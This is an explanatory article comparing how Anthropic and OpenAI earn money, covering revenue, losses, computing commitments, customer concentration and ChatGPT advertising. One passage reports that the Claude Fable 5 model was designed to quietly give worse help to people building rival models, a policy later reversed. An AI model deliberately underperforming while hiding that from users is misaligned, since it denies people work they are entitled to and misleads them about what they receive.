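# Anthropic and OpenAI: business customers, consumer products and the theory of disruption

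## How do Anthropic and OpenAI make their money?

Anthropic and OpenAI are San Francisco companies that develop large language models and sell access to them. These models are AI systems that read and write text and computer code. OpenAI, the older of the two, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and became widely known in November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, a chat assistant that anyone could use for free. Anthropic makes a rival family of models called Claude.

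Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Among them were Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research and now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president. The founders have explained the break mainly as a disagreement about how to develop powerful AI safely. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. (An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.)

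Anthropic and OpenAI now sell similar products. Anthropic sells Claude as a chat assistant, as a model that other companies build into their own software, and as Claude Code, an AI coding agent that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, a coding agent called Codex, and its models on similar terms. Their customers have differed much more. Anthropic grew by selling to businesses, and Claude Code was a large part of the appeal, while OpenAI started with the huge public audience that ChatGPT had attracted.

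### What customers pay for

AI developers earn money in four main ways: from other companies whose software calls their models, from contracts with businesses, from personal subscriptions and from advertising.

Software calls a model through an API, an interface that also meters and bills for use. Use is priced by the token, a small piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers usually quote one price per million tokens that the model reads and a higher price per million that it writes. If those prices are $5 and $25, a coding agent that reads two million tokens of a customer's files in an afternoon and writes 100,000 tokens costs the customer $10 plus $2.50, or $12.50. Agents make this usage-based pricing lucrative because they reread their files and results at each step, and so go through far more text than a chat does. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed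 for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, expects usage charges to eventually replace subscriptions.

Each answer also has an inference cost, the computing cost of running the trained model. When customers pay by the token, revenue rises with that cost. Under a fixed monthly fee, revenue stays the same however much a customer uses the model, so a light user leaves the developer a margin and a heavy user can cost more than the fee. A free user costs the developer money and pays nothing. Advertising is one way to cover that cost, and OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI put its ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

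Business contracts often combine these arrangements. A company may buy seats for its staff at a fixed fee per head, commit to a minimum spend on tokens in return for a discount, or do both. It may also buy from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which resells the model and keeps a cut. Anthropic and OpenAI treat that cut differently in their accounts.

Press reports on both companies use two measures of sales. Recognised revenue is the sales a company counts in its accounts for a past period; if a customer pays for a year in advance, the company counts a twelfth of the payment each month. Run-rate revenue, or annualised revenue, is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), while its recognised revenue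 for 2025 was about $4.6 billion. The figures differ because Anthropic was growing so fast that by the end of the year it was selling at about twice its average pace for the year.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT since 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83, and the first trade, at $111.50, briefly put its value above $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous largest, by the rocket company SpaceX in June, raised $75 billion.

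Anthropic had to disclose its finances to list its shares. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. The full-year figures are audited, but the 2026 figures are interim and unaudited.

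Anthropic added third-quarter results in its amended filing of 2 November. Revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year and 47% above the second quarter's $11.56 billion. Revenue had grown 144% from the first quarter to the second. Anthropic warns investors in the S-1 that it does not expect to keep growing at such rates.

Profit is harder to pin down because it is reported in several ways. The simplest measure is the operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It lost $693 million over the first half, so it must have lost almost $1.7 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic attributes the third-quarter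 loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing power under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

Anthropic reports an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion for the quarter, excluding the donation charges and share-based pay. The adjusted margin still fell from 19% of revenue to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase in revenue between the two quarters by about $600 million.

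Anthropic's net loss is much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of it, $72.4 billion in the first half and $21.9 billion in the third quarter, is an accounting effect of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As investors put a higher value on Anthropic, the shares that the noteholders stood to receive became worth more, and the company had to record the increase as an expense although it paid out no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) sets these revaluations aside, points to a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and calls the company profitable. That is fair as a statement about cash, but Anthropic had an operating loss, which includes what it pays staff in shares, of about $1.3 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

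A fairly small group of Anthropic's customers spends heavily. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Of these, more than 1,900 had passed $1 million and about 250 had passed $10 million. The count includes some prosumers, individuals who pay for a professional-grade tool, as well as organisations. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much as they did then. This growth in spending has depended on a constant supply of new models. More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, which Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, interprets as a race against customer turnover.

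Coverage of Anthropic includes two percentages close to 80% that are easy to confuse. The first is the share of revenue from usage-based pricing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that usage-based services brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions brought in the remaining $6.9 billion, which leaves no revenue from advertising. The second percentage is the share of revenue from businesses, which the analyst Rolfes estimated at roughly 80% before the S-1 was public. Usage-based and business revenue overlap, but some businesses buy fixed-fee subscriptions for their staff, and some individual programmers pay by the token. The 79% from the company's accounts therefore doesn't confirm Rolfes' estimate.

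According to its filing, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion is due through 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity. About $213.8 billion is less firm because the arrangements include termination rights or depend on conditions that haven't been met. Contracts without a fixed dollar amount may add another $150 billion to $175 billion.

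Anthropic's computing commitments include $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Four quarters of sales at the third-quarter level would bring in $67.8 billion, so Anthropic needs further growth to cover that bill out of sales, though it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its customers have not made commitments on a similar scale. Rolfes describes the revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual, and customers who pay by the token can cut back in any month. Anthropic defends its commitments by arguing that long-term capacity costs less than the short-term computing that pushed it into loss. That saving depends on demand continuing to rise, because Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if demand stalls.

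### What OpenAI has let out

OpenAI has published no S-1 and has put off any listing until 2027. Its revenue figures come from executives' remarks and from journalists who spoke to investors or saw documents meant for them. These figures give a total and a rough split, without tables of customers and commitments like Anthropic's, so their details deserve less confidence.

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI told investors the numbers on a call on 10 November and declined to comment publicly. Its losses are far heavier than Anthropic's. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according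 to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which cites documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. Because revenue grew faster, the loss per dollar of sales shrank from about $1.50 to $1.09.

OpenAI started 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses now brought in the larger share, which she had earlier expected to happen only around the end of the year. These figures come from 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), relaying CNBC's reporting. It also reports that in July consumer revenue grew 20% over the previous month and business revenue grew 32%. Consumer revenue was therefore still growing, and lost its majority only because business revenue grew faster.

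In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the business side had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of revenue. On revenue of $10 billion, that is more than $5 billion, but neither executive is reported to have given a more exact share.

### Comparing the two

The figures of $17 billion and $10 billion exaggerate the gap between the companies, because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share on certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is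 responsible for delivering the product.

The difference in counting method has a large effect. In September several outlets reported a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI, but in October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. OpenAI had calculated the higher number for investors who wanted to see its sales counted Anthropic's way. If the same ratio held across the third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method. This rough conversion would cut the gap between the companies from $7 billion to about $3 billion.

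The method of counting doesn't change the operating result in dollars, because any provider's cut counted as revenue is also subtracted as an expense. OpenAI's headline loss of $10.9 billion excludes share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's headline loss of $567 million includes share-based pay, along with the donation charges.

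| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as each company counts it | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result, without share-based pay | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Operating result with share-based pay | $0.6 billion loss | about $13.5 billion loss |

The gap is about $13 billion for a single quarter on either line, far too much for accounting choices to explain. Investors have nonetheless valued the two companies similarly. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its listing.

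## Why did Anthropic start with businesses and programmers?

Anthropic's accounts reflect its choice to focus on companies and programmers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* lists image generators, AI browsers and shopping tools among the products Anthropic has declined to build. EMARKETER expects 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

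Anthropic's fullest explanations of this choice date from 2026, when it had already succeeded. They are good evidence of how the company sees its business now, but weaker evidence of what the founders planned in 2021. The outside analysts who supply several of the reasons below also knew the result when they wrote.

### Reasons for the focus

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in an interview for Nolan's *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (2026), "We build consumer products, but for us, really, the focus is enterprise." He said Anthropic first made its models good at coding, because a model that codes well can also operate other software. It then tried its agents on technical customers before adapting them for everyone else, starting with Cowork, a version for people who don't program.

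Businesses also pay more per user, at least when their staff write code. In the third quarter of 2026, users on Anthropic's enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The S-1 compares them with an enterprise Claude Code user at the 95th percentile of spending, who spends about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month, according to *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis heard from corporate customers that many technology-minded companies in the Fortune 500 spend well under $2,000 a year per employee on AI, and that most of the larger sums come from their engineering and data science departments.

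Coding suits an AI agent because a computer can check much of the work. An agent can write a function, run the project's tests, read the error message and try again, all before a programmer looks at the result. There is no such test for a contract or a marketing plan. Code that passes its tests can still be bad, but the tests catch many mistakes early. They also help in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries a task many times and learns from a score, because they can produce the score automatically.

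The analyst Raphaëlle d'Ornano, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *The $380B orchestration bet* (2026), argues that coding was the first field where agents were reliable enough for production use, and she calls it a "wedge" into companies. Programmers build and connect a company's systems, so the agent they adopt is well placed to spread to the rest of the staff. This theory comes from outside Anthropic, but it fits the order of work that Cherny described.

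Programmers are also quick to try new tools. Hobart describes Anthropic's first customers as the earliest adopters: engineers at the companies keenest on AI, start-ups, and above all Anthropic's own staff. He points out that these customers can pay twice. A programmer pays for the tokens Claude uses to write, say, a trip planner, and if the planner itself calls Claude, Anthropic earns more each time someone uses it. Hobart does not estimate how much revenue this brings in.

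Anthropic's engineers use the company's own products. Cherny said that his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code, and Dario Amodei said in January that some engineers there no longer write code themselves. *The uncomfortable part of Claude Code's enterprise story* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary on the S-1, cites a claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, but warns that the number depends on what counts as a contribution and can hide a lot of human review. Daily use lets the staff find faults quickly, but it may be a poorer guide to what people outside software want, since few of them work like AI engineers.

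The last reason is that AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so a better coding model helps its developer build the next model sooner. Mowshowitz identifies this as the core business plan in the S-1, where Anthropic calls it "closing the loop", and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. But OpenAI and Google can use their own coding models in the same way, so Anthropic gains ground only if its tools are better or its researchers use them better.

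### From supplying coding tools to selling one

Anthropic sold models to companies that made coding tools before it sold its own. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, made Anthropic popular with programmers, many of whom used Claude through another company's product. One of the best known of these products was Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI from the start-up Anysphere. Anysphere bought tokens from Anthropic and other model developers and charged programmers a monthly fee.

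This gave Anthropic sales without having to build an editor or find individual customers. But Anysphere controlled the relationship with programmers and could steer them to another developer's model. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that this is a weak position for a model developer. Cheaper models soon catch up with expensive ones, he writes, and if customers can swap one model for another, most of the profit goes to whoever controls the place where people work. Model developers therefore have a strong reason to replace the software companies that buy from them.

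Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. It began as a command-line program, which programmers use by typing instructions in a text window. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, according to the investment firm Inter Capital, and $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to the analyst Rolfes. Rolfes told Morningstar that Claude Code was the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth.

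Anthropic's total run rate was about $14 billion that February, according to SiliconANGLE, so Claude Code made up roughly 18%. Coding as a whole accounted for more, because much of the remaining revenue came from companies whose own products use Claude to write code. How much more is unclear because the accounts divide revenue by billing method, not by product.

Claude Code made Anthropic a competitor of its own customers, and its prices were hard to match. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison found that his use of Claude Code over 30 days would have cost $1,199.79 at API prices. He was paying $100 a month. Thompson cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 plan buys up to $8,000 worth of Claude tokens. To give Willison the same amount of Claude, a company like Anysphere would have had to pay about $1,200 for tokens, less any discount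 it had negotiated, while competing with its own supplier's $100 subscription.

Anysphere could respond by offering models from several developers, which Claude Code did not, and by training its own, such as Composer, a coding model it released in October 2025. SemiAnalysis counts start-ups that build on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models among the heaviest buyers of AI, so by competing with them Anthropic risked losing large accounts to other developers. It appears to have judged that a direct relationship with programmers was worth that risk. Willison argues that sales through the API are becoming less important to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

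Nolan reports that Microsoft's main engineering teams had widely adopted Claude Code by January 2026, even though the company sells a rival coding assistant, GitHub Copilot.

### Revenue from a dollar of computing

Computing power is scarce for both companies, so it is useful to compare customers by the revenue each brings in per dollar of computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to its customers and had revenue of $16.3 billion, or roughly 15 cents of computing per dollar of revenue. That excludes $9.7 billion of computing for research. Kahn also relays Anthropic's claim that it earns more than $2 for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The claim must use a narrower count of computing or a different period, because revenue for the half-year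 was about $1.35 per dollar of serving and research computing combined.

The S-1 comparison implies that a heavy business user of Claude Code spends up to $1,500 a month. Anthropic estimates that programmers at large companies average $13 a day, up from $6 earlier (Rojas, 2026, *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*), or about $260 for a month of 20 working days. Willison notes that enterprise customers now pay API prices. At 15 cents of computing per dollar charged, serving the heavy user costs about $225 a month.

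There are no published figures on the typical free user of Claude, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose someone sends ten messages a day for 30 days, and for each one the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 400. Over the month it reads 600,000 tokens and writes 120,000. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, those tokens are worth $6, and the computing costs about 90 cents. The $225 of computing that serves one heavy business user would serve 250 of these free users. To bring in the same $1,500 as the business user, each free user would have to be worth $6 a month in advertising or later sales.

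The table adds two subscribers, using Willison's count of his own tokens and the SemiAnalysis estimate for the $200 plan.

| Customer, per month | Pays | Tokens at API prices | Estimated computing cost | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy business user of Claude Code | $1,500 | $1,500 | $225 | $6.67 |
| Programmer on the $100 plan | $100 | $1,200 | $180 | $0.56 |
| Subscriber who uses up the $200 plan | $200 | $8,000 | $1,200 | $0.17 |
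| Free chat user (illustrative) | $0 | $6 | $0.90 | $0 |

The 15-cent rate is an average over all of Anthropic's sales, including discounted tokens and subscriptions, so the computing for a dollar's worth of tokens at full API prices probably costs less. Willison's subscription would break even at a rate of about 8 cents. Changing the rate doesn't change the order of the rows, and Anthropic loses money on the heaviest $200 subscriber unless the rate is below 2.5 cents.

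Anthropic still has reasons to serve free users and subsidised subscribers. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* explains that Anthropic counts the cost of computing for free users as sales and marketing, and that it told investors free access is largely a way to build awareness and habits. The article interprets free use as a way to get developers to try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. Thompson suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI also subsidise subscriptions to get records of real work, which they can use to improve their models.

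### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic now presents its founders' concern with safety as a business advantage. Cherny told Nolan that the safety mission appeals to corporate customers who worry about security and compliance. This is plausible, since a bank that gives an agent access to its files wants a careful supplier. But Cherny works for Anthropic and gave no figures for how many customers chose Claude for this reason.

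Thompson's argument is about Anthropic's staff more than its customers. He thinks commercial pressure pushes any AI developer to get closer to users, collect their data and keep its best technology from rivals, and that Anthropic does all of this in the name of safety. He believes the staff are sincere in seeing themselves as the people most worried about powerful AI and so the right people to build it, and that this lets the company compete hard without internal conflict. OpenAI, by contrast, spent the years after ChatGPT divided over whether to be a research laboratory or a consumer company, and lost many of its people to Anthropic. Thompson admires Anthropic's unity of purpose but also says he fears it.

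Thompson's best example comes from the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 is the public version, with added safeguards, of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had earlier described as too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable would quietly give worse help to anyone building a competing frontier model, and that it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism it backed down, and Fable now passes such requests to an older model and tells the user. Thompson concludes that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be making such models. Anthropic gave a narrower reason, that it did not want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Business customers had a more practical reason to worry, because a supplier had been prepared to make its product worse without telling them.

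Thompson's account explains less well the occasions when Anthropic lost business because of its safety position. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers. It said that the order gave no details and that officials seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, which in its view exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Thompson writes that the report of the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing.

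Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Lutkus 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*), so customers who had moved work to the new model lost it for nearly three weeks with almost no warning. It is hard to say how far Anthropic brought this on itself. Its warnings about Mythos gave the government a reason to take the risk seriously, but Thompson thinks a model this capable would eventually have led to a clash with Washington. Anthropic and the government had quarrelled earlier in the year over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

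A dispute about data lasted longer. From 9 June, Anthropic kept all prompts to and responses from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applies the rule on every platform that offers them. Personal subscribers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their data. But many businesses had negotiated contracts under which it stored nothing, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the new rule overrode those contracts and allowed no opt-out. Law firms, hospitals and banks often have legal duties that limit who may hold their clients' information, so the rule prevented some of the customers who should most value a cautious supplier from using the best model.

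Anthropic defended the rule by arguing that some misuse shows up only across many requests. For example, a criminal using a company's stolen login is hard to detect without watching the traffic for unusual behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, proposes keeping the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring for misuse without keeping customers' data, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In November, Anthropic's business customers got the option to store the records on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

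Thompson suspected in June that Anthropic would eventually train its models on the stored data if customers tolerated the retention rule. Customers did not, and Anthropic changed the rule within three months. Mowshowitz names the rule as one cause of the slower growth in the third quarter, along with models that customers liked less and a possible seasonal dip. Nobody has separated the three effects, so it is unknown how much the rule slowed growth.

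### Weaknesses of the focus

Dependence on coding is the most obvious weakness and the hardest to measure, because the accounts do not show revenue by use. Kedrosky expects growth to slow as what he calls the coding era ends, while SemiAnalysis expects cybersecurity, and then office work in general, to repeat what happened in coding. So far there is little evidence of this in office work. Enterprise users without Claude Code pay an average of less than $75 a month, much less than a programmer's bill. OpenAI's Codex also now competes for programmers.

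Anthropic also relies on a small number of very large buyers. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the top five together accounted for about 25%, according to 华尔街见闻. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is an average of about $1.7 billion each. Spending by buyers this large can quickly stop growing. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites an index that the payments company Ramp compiles from transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses, in which spending by the top 1% peaked in July. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of businesses, but Anthropic's growth also slowed. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

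Few of these customers have contracts that commit them to stay. Kahn reports that at the end of June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace. It has been trying to move more customers to multi-year contracts they cannot cancel.

About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. These companies take a share of these sales, rent Anthropic much of its computing power and sell competing AI services. Kedrosky compares Anthropic to the software makers who depended on Windows while competing with Microsoft.

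Finally, customers who pay by the token can switch to whichever model is best that month, so Anthropic has to keep offering the best one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter, when users were unhappy with several of its Opus models and impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Even a successful new model can reduce revenue at first. Anthropic says in the S-1 that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer who switches has to run about two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

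## What does OpenAI gain from the largest consumer AI product?

OpenAI became a consumer company largely by accident. Until late 2022 it sold its models mainly to software developers through an API. On 30 November it released ChatGPT as a free research preview to see how people would use a chat model and where it would fail. A million people signed up within five days, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In February OpenAI added ChatGPT Plus, a subscription that still costs $20 a month.

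ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in July 2026. OpenAI had aimed to get there by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). ChatGPT still grew much faster than Facebook, which took eight and a half years from its launch to reach a billion users, according to *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data).

In December 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying Bloomberg's report, compares this with February, when OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Over those ten months, the paying total grew by about 70% if the December figure includes business users, or the number of personal subscribers doubled if it covers only them.

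The weekly figure probably overstates the number of people who use ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. At that time OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so it could count someone twice if they had two accounts or used a phone and a laptop without logging in. Nobody outside OpenAI has a reliable estimate of the overlap, and there is no evidence that OpenAI inflated the number on purpose.

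### The case for the consumer position

A large audience helps OpenAI through habit and name recognition, and habit is probably more important. Someone who already asks ChatGPT about recipes and tax forms has little reason to compare assistants before the next question. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites an EMARKETER forecast that 36.6% of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, against 27.4% for Google's Gemini, with Claude far behind both. EMARKETER's lower figure of 30% for ChatGPT would reduce its lead over Gemini to 2.6 percentage points.

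ChatGPT also stores past conversations and facts about the user, so a new assistant starts at a disadvantage. Users can reduce that disadvantage by asking ChatGPT to summarize what it has stored and pasting the summary into a competitor's product. Switching gets harder once the assistant has access to email, calendars and shopping accounts.

New users cost OpenAI little to win, because many people try a famous free product without being prompted by an advertisement. Having so many users also protects OpenAI from sudden losses. Five customers bring in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, whereas losing any one ChatGPT subscriber would barely affect OpenAI's.

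Finally, people tell ChatGPT what they want to buy, what they can spend and what worries them, and advertisers and shops value that information. Colin Fleming, a marketing chief at OpenAI, said in August that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. Without a definition of that term, it is hard to know how many of those users are close to buying something.

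In October, venture investor Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital told Forlini that OpenAI's consumer brand was an advantage. Jonathan Tower of Catapult, also a venture investor, added that it could lead to higher margins. More than nine in ten users currently pay nothing, so those margins depend mostly on advertising.

### Selling advertising

Altman paused OpenAI's work on advertising in December 2025 with an internal "code red", according to PPC Land. The first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February 2026. Only adults on the free plan or Go, a subscription cheaper than Plus, see them.

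OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system chooses an ad by matching those businesses have submitted with the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, with past chats and past reactions to ads. Someone researching recipes may see an ad for a grocery delivery service. OpenAI labels the ad, places it apart from the answer and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. It promises that advertisers cannot influence answers or read conversations. During the test it kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

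The advertising business reached a run rate of $100 million within six weeks and $1 billion by the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August, and MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) reports 60,000 on 7 October. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of more than 100,000 and an expansion to 89 countries. That total includes everyone who has run a campaign since February, so the number advertising at any one time is smaller.

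Sarah Friar said in early December that ads had reached a run rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether that pace will last. Annualizing revenue from the busiest shopping days of the year overstates what almost any advertising business earns in a year, so the safer figure is $2 billion, about 4% of OpenAI's total run rate of roughly $50 billion.

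Most evidence on how people respond to ChatGPT ads comes from OpenAI. In March it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users rarely dismissed ads, but it gave no numbers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that one online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, and that a technology partner traced more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads to new customers. As the seller of the ads, OpenAI would naturally pick its best cases. Days before it published these results, agencies had complained on LinkedIn that the ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

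Prices fell as well. OpenAI started at $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000. By April the price was reportedly between $15 and $40, and the minimum was $50,000 (The Keyword relays both figures). Advertisers may have found the launch price too high, or OpenAI may have been making ads affordable for smaller businesses, which by August brought in what OpenAI called a material share of the revenue.

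### Is ChatGPT an aggregator?

Ben Thompson's theory of aggregators, set out on Stratechery in 2015, is the usual argument that an audience like this should give a company lasting power. Newspapers once had power because they owned the presses and delivery vans. The internet made distribution almost free, so power moved to whoever had the users. Google doesn't own the websites it lists, but they depend on it for visitors and have to accept its terms.

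Thompson defined aggregators more strictly in 2017. An aggregator has a direct relationship with its users, pays almost nothing to serve each additional user, and runs a network in which users attract suppliers, who improve the service and so attract more users at a falling cost.

ChatGPT clearly has a direct relationship with its users, at least those who log in. It has only part of the network effect. Users have attracted advertisers, but more advertisers don't attract more users, because people don't open ChatGPT to see ads. Shops and apps could attract more users if connecting to them lets ChatGPT finish a task instead of only describing how to do it.

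The theory fits OpenAI worst on the cost condition, because every answer has an inference cost. An aggregator can afford some cost per user, as YouTube does when it stores and streams video, if each user brings in more than that. But a chatbot's cost is less predictable, because prices per token fall from one generation of models to the next while agents use many more tokens per task. OpenAI's 1.2 billion users also do not give it the kind of hold over its main suppliers that Google has over websites, since chip makers and data-centre owners have plenty of other customers.

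OpenAI's management now treats users and money as separate goals. Greg Brockman told staff in a memo on 3 December that the number of users would no longer be the company's most important measure, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), which retells Bloomberg's report. The new measure is "time-discounted revenue", or expected future sales converted into their value today. Brockman called weekly users a proxy that needs a further step to become revenue. He also wrote that using computing power more efficiently lets OpenAI put more of it into work that earns money, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*.

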